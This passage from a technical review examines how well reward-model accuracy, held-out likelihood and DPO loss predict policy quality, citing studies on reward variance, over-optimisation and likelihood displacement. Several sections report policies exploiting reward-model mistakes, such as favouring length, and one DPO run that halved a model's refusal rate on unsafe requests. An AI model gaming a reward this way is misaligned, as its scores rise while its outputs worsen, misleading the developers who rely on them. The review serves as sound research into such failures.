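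The formula for the implicit reward allows this. With beta at 0.1, the policy needs to make correct responses at most about 22,000 times more likely to score every correct response 1 higher than every incorrect one. If correct responses started with a total probability of one in a trillion, the policy would still almost never write one. None of the policy's own responses contained a correct route, although every held-out pair did.

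### Drawing comparisons from the current policy

Defenders of held-out measures can reply that the problem is the old pairs, not likelihood or accuracy. A developer can sample pairs from the current policy, have people label them, and replace them as the policy changes. In the example of the rare bad response, suppose the optimised policy writes the bad type 63% of the time. About 47% of its pairs would compare the bad type with an ordinary response. The reward model's loss across the new pairs would be about 2.1 nats above the entropy floor, so even 100 labelled pairs would be enough to detect the problem.

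The same labels can also improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of training in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each. If each round covers a distance of *d*/*k* and the constants stay the same, adding up the gains gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Using *k* rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by *bd* log *k*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. They did not test the prediction.

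Experiments support part of this reply. Lin, Seto and colleagues started from a Gemma-2B policy trained with DPO and continued for two rounds, each time scoring eight new responses per prompt and training on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. New responses helped more when the reward model handled unfamiliar text better. But the reward models stayed fixed, and the explicit one was also more accurate on its original held-out data, so choosing by accuracy on the old pairs would have picked the better model here.

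In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model during reinforcement learning. Their method, SAVE, adds a small network that predicts the average reward of the policy's responses to each prompt. It treats new responses that score clearly above this average as good and those clearly below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate them further. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the improved reward model also had higher win rates, at 54.2% instead of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and 33.9% instead of 30.2% on Arena-Hard.

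These gains came without any new human labels, which is both the method's attraction and its main weakness, because the reward model's own scores determine which new responses count as good. If the reward model wrongly gave a bad response a reward of 5, SAVE would normally treat that response as good and reinforce the mistake. Correcting such an error requires a label from someone who can recognise it.

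Neither experiment tested whether likelihood on refreshed pairs predicts the final policy's quality better than likelihood on old ones. Refreshing the pairs also makes losses harder to compare over time. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more similar in quality, so raters disagree more often and the entropy floor rises. A reward model's loss could then increase even if its errors hadn't increased. To compare reward models fairly, a developer would have to score all of them on the same new pairs.

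If each refreshed pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, the human labels already give the policy's win rate without a reward model. The reward model's loss on those pairs helps decide whether to keep optimising against it. But the pairs can reveal only those reward model mistakes that the policy has already begun to exploit, and it may exploit others in the next round of training.

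## Whether reinforcement learning can use what the reward model has learned

Two reward models can be equally accurate on the held-out pairs and still produce different policies, even if those pairs closely resemble the policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps, and developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts, well before the policy reaches the ideal solution. Its quality at that point depends partly on how quickly the reward model moved it.

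### Reward variance

The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared score margin between two independently sampled responses, so it is low when the reward model scores the policy's usual responses almost equally.

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average reward fastest. Each response pushes the gradient in proportion to the difference between its reward and the mean. If every reward is close to the mean, every push is small. A standard inequality makes this precise:

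$$\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big\|^2}$$

The last factor does not depend on the rewards, so when the variance is near zero, the objective is nearly flat and no small step improves it much. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the same thing happens with PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

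Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. If the policy writes each half the time and their rewards differ by 1, the variance is 0.25. If the rewards differ by 0.01, it is 0.000025. The variance is also low, at about 0.001, if the rewards differ by 1 but the policy writes the better response only once in 1,000 attempts.

### Perfect accuracy and slow training

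Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance at the start keeps training slow. Low variance makes both the initial gradient and the objective's higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once the policy begins to move. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes this lower bound ten times higher. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

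The next theorem compares two reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write. The other gives a high reward to one good response and gets almost every other comparison wrong. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Yet training with it raises the gold reward in a time at most proportional to one over the good response's initial probability, whereas training with the perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long.

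At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so accuracy itself isn't harmful. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. If one reward model rewards only response A and another rewards only response B, the first is useful to a policy that sometimes writes A and the second to a policy that sometimes writes B, so no single ranking of the two is right for both policies. This may partly explain why reward models in *RewardBench 2* worked better with policies of their own lineage.

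The last two theorems assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter, and all three assume exact gradients and tiny steps.

#### Experiments with a compressed gold reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy instead of the dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half the policy's training prompts, which leaves the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. They then trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table shows three of the five learned reward models and both versions of the gold reward.

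| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed gold reward than with less accurate reward models. At first, training on a learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training, and over-optimisation could set in.

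After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations depend heavily on the compressed model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so comparing those five can't show which property mattered. In another run, with a 1-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on the reward models' training data, the two rankings differed, but neither property predicted the rise in gold reward well. The correlations were 0.26 for variance and 0.05 for accuracy. The ordinary reward models' variances were close together in that run, so differences in variance could explain less of the difference in gold reward.

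Variance correlated more reliably with how fast the learned reward itself rose (0.66 to 0.98 across all settings). The theory would suggest this, since a higher learned reward helps only if the reward model is right about what is better.

The variances in the table also depend on how the researchers scaled the rewards. To put the reward models on a common scale, they divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Each variance is therefore roughly the share of the total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share was about a quarter. The rest came from differences between prompts, which affect neither the held-out loss nor the best policy. A reward model with large differences between prompts can therefore have small margins after normalisation.

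#### Different policies, different best reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the rise in gold reward for three of the policies.

| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 86.0% | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.320 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
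| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.280 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.274 |

The best reward model was different for each of the three policies, although accuracy on a fixed set of pairs ranks the reward models the same way for all three. Choosing by variance alone can fail too. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was the least accurate and produced the smallest gains in gold reward for these three policies.

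#### An earlier result with small models

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues had already reported in October 2024 that the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models gave the best results.

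Reward variance doesn't consistently explain this. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that led to the best policy gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality. The measurements were also imprecise, because the reward models that scored the finished policies were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate ones used in training. A policy could have looked worse partly because of scoring errors.

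### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is a mistake, because some errors hardly affect training and others speed it up. They study a simplified policy in which each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

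$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's current average reward. A response gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often.

In the paper's main example, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1 each. The policy initially writes the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 45% in total, so the average reward is zero. The best response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre response's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The probability of the best response therefore falls at first as the policy shifts to the mediocre one. Training then stalls because a policy that nearly always writes the same response has almost no reward variance.

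Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward becomes −0.9, and only the best response is above it. Its logit rises while all the others fall, so the policy moves directly towards the best response.

Initial reward variance is 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the mistaken ones, yet the mistaken rewards train the policy faster. Choosing the reward function with the higher initial variance would therefore have meant choosing the one that trains more slowly. Shang and colleagues point out that the problem with the correct rewards is that the variance collapses later in training.

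The extra time needed with the correct rewards provably grows without limit as the best response's initial probability shrinks. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, though. Making the best response a million times rarer increases that ratio by a factor of less than three. The result also assumes that learning one response doesn't affect the others. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, as two decent answers to a question often are, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best.

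#### Harmful and benign errors

High rewards for bad responses lead to over-optimisation, but even a middling reward can be harmful. If the policy already writes a bad response often, a middling reward for it can cause training to stall, as happened with the mediocre response.

An error is usually benign if the response's reward stays below the policy's average, since training then still makes the response less likely. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect if training is short enough. This is compatible with the earlier example, in which the best policy with beta at 0.5 wrote a rare bad type of response 69% of the time, because training would only eventually reach that policy and Shang and colleagues' result covers a limited period. As that period gets longer, the probability of the misjudged responses has to be exponentially smaller for the errors to have little effect.

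#### Partial credit in a real language model

Shang and colleagues found a similar stall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One required the answer to start with a verb, and the other, which was much harder, required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When the policy received half a point for each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it received a point only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

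Withholding partial credit therefore avoided the stall but introduced another risk, because the policy could not learn until it had written some fully correct answers by chance.

### Harm-aware accuracy

To put the theory to use, Shang and colleagues changed the definition of accuracy so that it ignores one kind of error that is probably benign. For a prompt *x* with a chosen response *y*⁺ and one or more rejected responses, harm-aware accuracy is

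$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y_1^-,\ldots,\,y_K^-)\in S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar r(x)\}\Big]$$

*S* is the test set, the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and *r̄*(*x*) is the average reward of the policy's responses, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5 and the policy's responses 0.9 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct because the rejected response scores well below the policy's average.

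A weakness of the definition is that a reward model can get a perfect harm-aware score even if it ranks the dataset's responses in the wrong order. If those responses are poor and the policy is strong, the reward model only has to rate all of them below the policy's responses.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four language models and 13 reward models. They trained a policy for every combination with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as the gold reward, and repeated each run three times. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, between each measure and the rise in gold reward.

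| Starting policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models and made little or no difference for the others. Before rounding, every correlation on the training prompts was below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these can be distinguished from zero. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was more likely to write did not consistently help.

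The measure was more useful for picking a single reward model. For both Llama models, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best of the 13, whereas choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% and 18% of the possible gain. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy did slightly worse than choosing by ordinary accuracy, losing 22% instead of 16%.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse guide for all four policies, and for OLMo it ranked the reward models in nearly reverse order. The researchers attribute this to the difference in prompts. A difference in preferences can't be the reason, because they had relabelled the benchmark's pairs with the gold reward.

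The results for one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, depended heavily on the policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, sixth among the 13. It produced OLMo's largest gain, but with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the gold reward collapsed and the trained policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting point. A failure this severe looks more like the policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes than learning slowly. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy, 85.0%, did not indicate the problem.

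### What this means for likelihood

Held-out likelihood has an advantage over accuracy here because it penalises margins that are too small. Suppose every pair has a true margin of 1, so 73% of raters prefer the better response. Two reward models rank all the pairs correctly, but one always gives a margin of 1 and the other a margin of 0.01. Their accuracy is the same, but their expected losses are 0.582 and 0.691 nats.

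The model with the lower loss also trains a policy faster, provided its margins are as large on the policy's responses as on the held-out pairs. The table adds two reward models whose margins differ between the two. The last column shows how long a policy takes to go from writing each of two responses half the time to writing the better one 90% of the time. These times come from the equation for the logits with no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

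| Margin on held-out pairs | Margin on policy's responses | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.582 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 73% | 0.691 | 664 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 73% | 0.582 | 664 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 73% | 0.691 | 6.6 |

The third reward model could arise if each held-out pair contains one response from a strong language model and one from a weak one, while the policy's responses differ in subtler ways that barely change the reward. Its held-out likelihood would be as high as the first model's. A developer can detect the small margins without labels by sampling several responses to each prompt and computing the variance of their rewards. But the developer needs labels to find out whether the margins should be larger, because the policy's responses may be about equally good.

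#### Normalisation and beta

If the margins are too small by the same factor everywhere, dividing all the rewards by their overall standard deviation restores the speed of training, just as fitting a temperature restores the loss. Neither adjustment works if the margins are 1 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half. The loss is then about 0.637 even at the best temperature. Held-out loss, unlike accuracy, could therefore detect a reward model like Razin and colleagues' compressed one, as long as the compression also affected the held-out prompts.

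The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so margins of 0.01 and 1 have the same effect on training. In principle, this would undo the compression of the gold reward. It works less well if the real differences between responses have shrunk but the reward model's errors have not, because the division enlarges both. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

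Experiments disagree on whether dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this division improved both win rates and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that the division sped up training on mathematics problems, most clearly in the middle of training. The division seems to help when the rewards are reliable and to hurt when they are noisy and close together.

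Small margins also change the policy that training converges to. With beta at 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the best policy for a margin of 0.01 writes the better response only 55% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for a margin of 1. Reducing beta to 0.0005 would correct this, but training would still be slower because the whole objective would be a hundredth of its original size. To restore the speed, the developer would also have to raise the learning rate or use an optimiser such as Adam, which largely adjusts for the overall scale.

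#### Which parts have been tested

Razin and colleagues' experiments support the link between low reward variance and slow growth in the learned reward. The evidence that variance predicts the gold reward is weaker, and the benefit of harm-aware accuracy is modest. No study appears to have tested whether held-out likelihood is better than accuracy at identifying reward models that train policies slowly. Razin, Chen, Shang and their colleagues all compared policy results with reward model accuracy, not with held-out loss.

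It is also unclear how much a developer would gain by measuring likelihood on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues tested this for accuracy and found no consistent benefit. When they replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the model they were optimising, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. Likelihood might benefit more, since it depends on the size of the reward margins as well as their direction.

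## Whether a lower held-out DPO loss means better outputs

In experiments, held-out DPO loss and output quality tend to improve together early in training, but the loss can keep improving after the outputs have started to get worse. This may be surprising, because the same model predicts the held-out labels and writes the responses. With an ordinary reward model, a developer can have a good held-out loss and still get a bad policy if reinforcement learning goes wrong, but DPO has no separate reinforcement learning stage.

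### Loss and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs and Llama for one. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch.

The researchers followed 1,000 training pairs to see whether the policy's rankings changed. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The policy's ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise.

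One of the hardest pairs shows why. A user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check the reviews on Trustpilot. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Under the reference policy, the short reply's log-probability was about 458 higher than the long one's. With beta at 0.1, the policy would give the chosen response the higher probability only if its loss on this pair fell below about 10⁻²⁰. The actual loss was 3.05, much worse than guessing.

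Chen and colleagues also had checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B answer 500 training prompts and used GPT-4 to compare the answers with the reference policy's. Win rate and policy ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling then, so a developer who trained until it reached its lowest value would have passed the checkpoint with the highest win rate. The researchers suspect that continuing to widen the margins damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

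A second experiment trained Pythia models with nine different weights, from 0 to 2, on the reference log-ratio in the DPO loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the weight was 1.25 or more. Ordinary DPO uses a weight of 1, so these higher weights give the reference policy more influence than usual.

These results come from one dataset, and the win rates come from one model size. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the exact point where the outputs began to get worse is uncertain.

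### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a larger set of runs. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, with seven values of beta for each. The related methods are IPO, which uses a squared loss in place of DPO's log loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts.

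For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Runs with a weak penalty on this movement often reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the evidence that the win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for Gao and colleagues' formula.

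The researchers also plotted win rate against the loss and against the accuracy of the implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had little or no relationship with accuracy. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models predicted preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. The results for the loss were similar.

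Differences in scale could explain part of the poor result for the loss, since the runs used different betas, but they can't explain the result for accuracy. With only 256 prompts, accuracy and win rate each have standard errors of around three percentage points, so the study is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one.

Length was one feature the models exploited. On held-out prompts, the length of a policy's own responses explained more of the variation in their implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the win-rate curve, but the win rate still eventually fell.

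### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss does not measure likelihood displacement, so a policy can reach the lowest possible loss while mostly writing a response that appears in no pair, as an earlier example showed. A study comparing DPO, IPO and SLiC tested whether training leads to such policies by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, using three example paths and a single preference between two of them.

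All three methods moved substantial probability to paths the network had never been shown. Repeated DPO runs ended with quite different probabilities, as expected if many solutions fit the preference equally well.

A low loss permits this shift, but it doesn't explain why training would favor one unlisted response over another. Part of the reason is how language models choose words. A model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and compares it with a list of numbers for each possible next token. If the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, each DPO step moves the representation towards the chosen token's numbers and away from the rejected token's. This can make other tokens more likely too.

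As a simple case, suppose each list contains one number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" is labeled as better than "Never". Subtracting −2 from −1 gives +1, so training increases the representation. This raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the score of "No", but it lowers the score of "Never" twice as fast. The table shows the result with beta at 1.

| Increase in representation | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Loss on "No" against "Never" |
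|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.04% | 96.2% | 0.049 |

The loss falls at every step, but the policy ends up giving the opposite answer. If every held-out pair compares "No" with "Never", the held-out loss falls in the same way. A policy that lowered only the score of "Never" could reach the same loss of 0.127, but it would write "No" about 92% of the time.

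Real models have thousands of numbers in each list, and training can change the tokens' numbers as well, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that the problem still occurs (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They first taught three language models to give the chosen one-word answers, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of that probability moved to forms of "Yes".

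Likelihood displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

A score derived for longer responses measures how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. The representations are summed over every position in each response, and the score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

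Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this fall and worked better than adding a loss term that rewarded the model for imitating the chosen responses.

#### When a fall in probability is expected

Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is minus a KL divergence, so the average can't be positive. When the policy moves away from the reference policy, the average log-probability of the chosen responses must therefore fall.

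A drop in the probability of the chosen responses need not hurt quality, since the policy may be learning to write better ones. In the summarisation runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the win rate at first rose as the held-out chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after they had lost a good deal of probability. So a developer can't tell from this drop alone that a policy is bad. Quality depends on which responses become more likely, and finding that out requires sampling from the policy.

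### What the remedies do to win rate

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes displacement partly to pairs whose responses are nearly the same. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. In another, both responses are the single word "Female". DPO can learn nothing from identical responses, and with nearly identical ones it has to separate two texts that share most of their words.

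Their method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below 1, so lowering both log-probabilities equally raises the loss. In the earlier worked pair, training lowered the chosen log-probability by 2 and the rejected one by 7, with beta at 0.1. With a multiplier of 0.75, the training loss is 0.544. Subtracting another 30 from both log-probabilities raises it to 0.928, whereas the ordinary DPO loss would stay at 0.474.

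However, the method reduces the reward margin. In experiments with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, it made the chosen responses more likely than DPO did but slightly lowered pairwise accuracy on test data. Yet Yang and colleagues report that its policies could outperform DPO's on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and consistently did so in a win-rate comparison. A developer choosing by pairwise accuracy could therefore have rejected the policy with the better outputs.

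#### Changing the penalty

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute displacement to the KL penalty. They show that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset instead of every possible response. If some response outside the dataset has a learned reward at least as high as any in it, the best policy under this weaker penalty cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability, because a response contributes least to the KL penalty at 37%.

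Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when a response keeps its original probability. The implicit reward becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the DPO reward with a beta that changes during training. If a response's probability halves, its effective beta doubles, so a further fall carries a larger penalty.

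Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). They also tested χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty. The table shows win rates against the starting model on 512 validation prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
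| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse, but its policies were hardly better than the model they started from. The reward formula may be part of the reason. The reward peaks when a response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy and declines after that, so training does little to make good responses much more common. But the experiments used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO. After one epoch, the methods did about equally well on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

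The effect on displacement was much clearer. Among chosen responses that lost probability in DPO's first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2%.

#### Combining several policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which splits the preference pairs into groups and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. It then combines the policies by giving each response essentially the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one policy mistakenly gives a bad response a high probability, the combined policy will still rarely produce it unless the others make the same mistake.

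Several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model's win rate against its starting point was 76.1% when trained with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus an imitation term. For Mistral, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order.

These figures come from each method's best epoch, which a developer would have to find by testing the outputs. But when PEPO combined enough policies, its win rate levelled off instead of falling, so choosing the wrong epoch would do less harm. Combining too many policies made the results worse for two of the models, because each policy had less data to learn from.

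### Choosing a checkpoint

A simpler remedy would be to stop DPO before the outputs get worse, if the held-out loss could be used to choose when. Barla and colleagues tested this and found that DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every starting model they tried. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was worse than the best one available. They describe validation loss as only a loose proxy for response quality.

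*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) looked for a better signal. The study built 161 preference pairs from a customer-service agent's successful and failed attempts at a set of tasks, trained the agent with 16 DPO settings, and tested it on those tasks. The table shows three of the settings.

| Implicit reward of chosen response | Reward margin | Pairwise accuracy | Result on the tasks |
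|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score of the 16 |
| −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Score on banking tasks fell to 0.01 |
| −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The worst of these three settings had the largest margin and the highest accuracy. Tang concludes that the most useful sign of a healthy run is a positive implicit reward for the chosen response, meaning that training has made that response more likely. The evidence is limited because there were few pairs and Tang does not say whether these figures came from held-out ones.

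The rule also conflicts with the summarisation results, in which win rates rose while the chosen responses became less likely. The kind of task may explain the difference. A customer-service agent often has only one correct next action, so making that action less likely is usually harmful. A good summary can be worded in many ways, so another wording can replace the chosen one.

Developers still select checkpoints by various rules. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the largest share of held-out pairs in which training raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, after adjusting for length. This is a form of pairwise accuracy, so it can be high even when both responses have become less likely. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*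 (2026) selects DPO checkpoints by accuracy on a development set instead of by loss.

The latter paper also shows that stopping at the lowest loss can mean stopping too early. In three runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, the held-out loss was lowest near step 600. One model did best on agent tasks at that step, but the other two did best at step 1,396, the end of the training budget. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that validation loss can diverge from output quality in supervised fine-tuning. Both losses measure how well a model predicts example text, so the mismatch is not limited to preference data.

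### Where held-out loss still helps

A held-out loss that rises while the training loss falls is a useful warning of overfitting, since the policy may be memorising labels. The held-out loss can also rise only because the margins have become too large, so a developer should check whether the rise remains after fitting a temperature. A rising loss is a good reason to test the outputs before training further. A falling loss is weaker evidence that training should continue, since Chen and colleagues' win rate had already begun to drop while the loss was improving.

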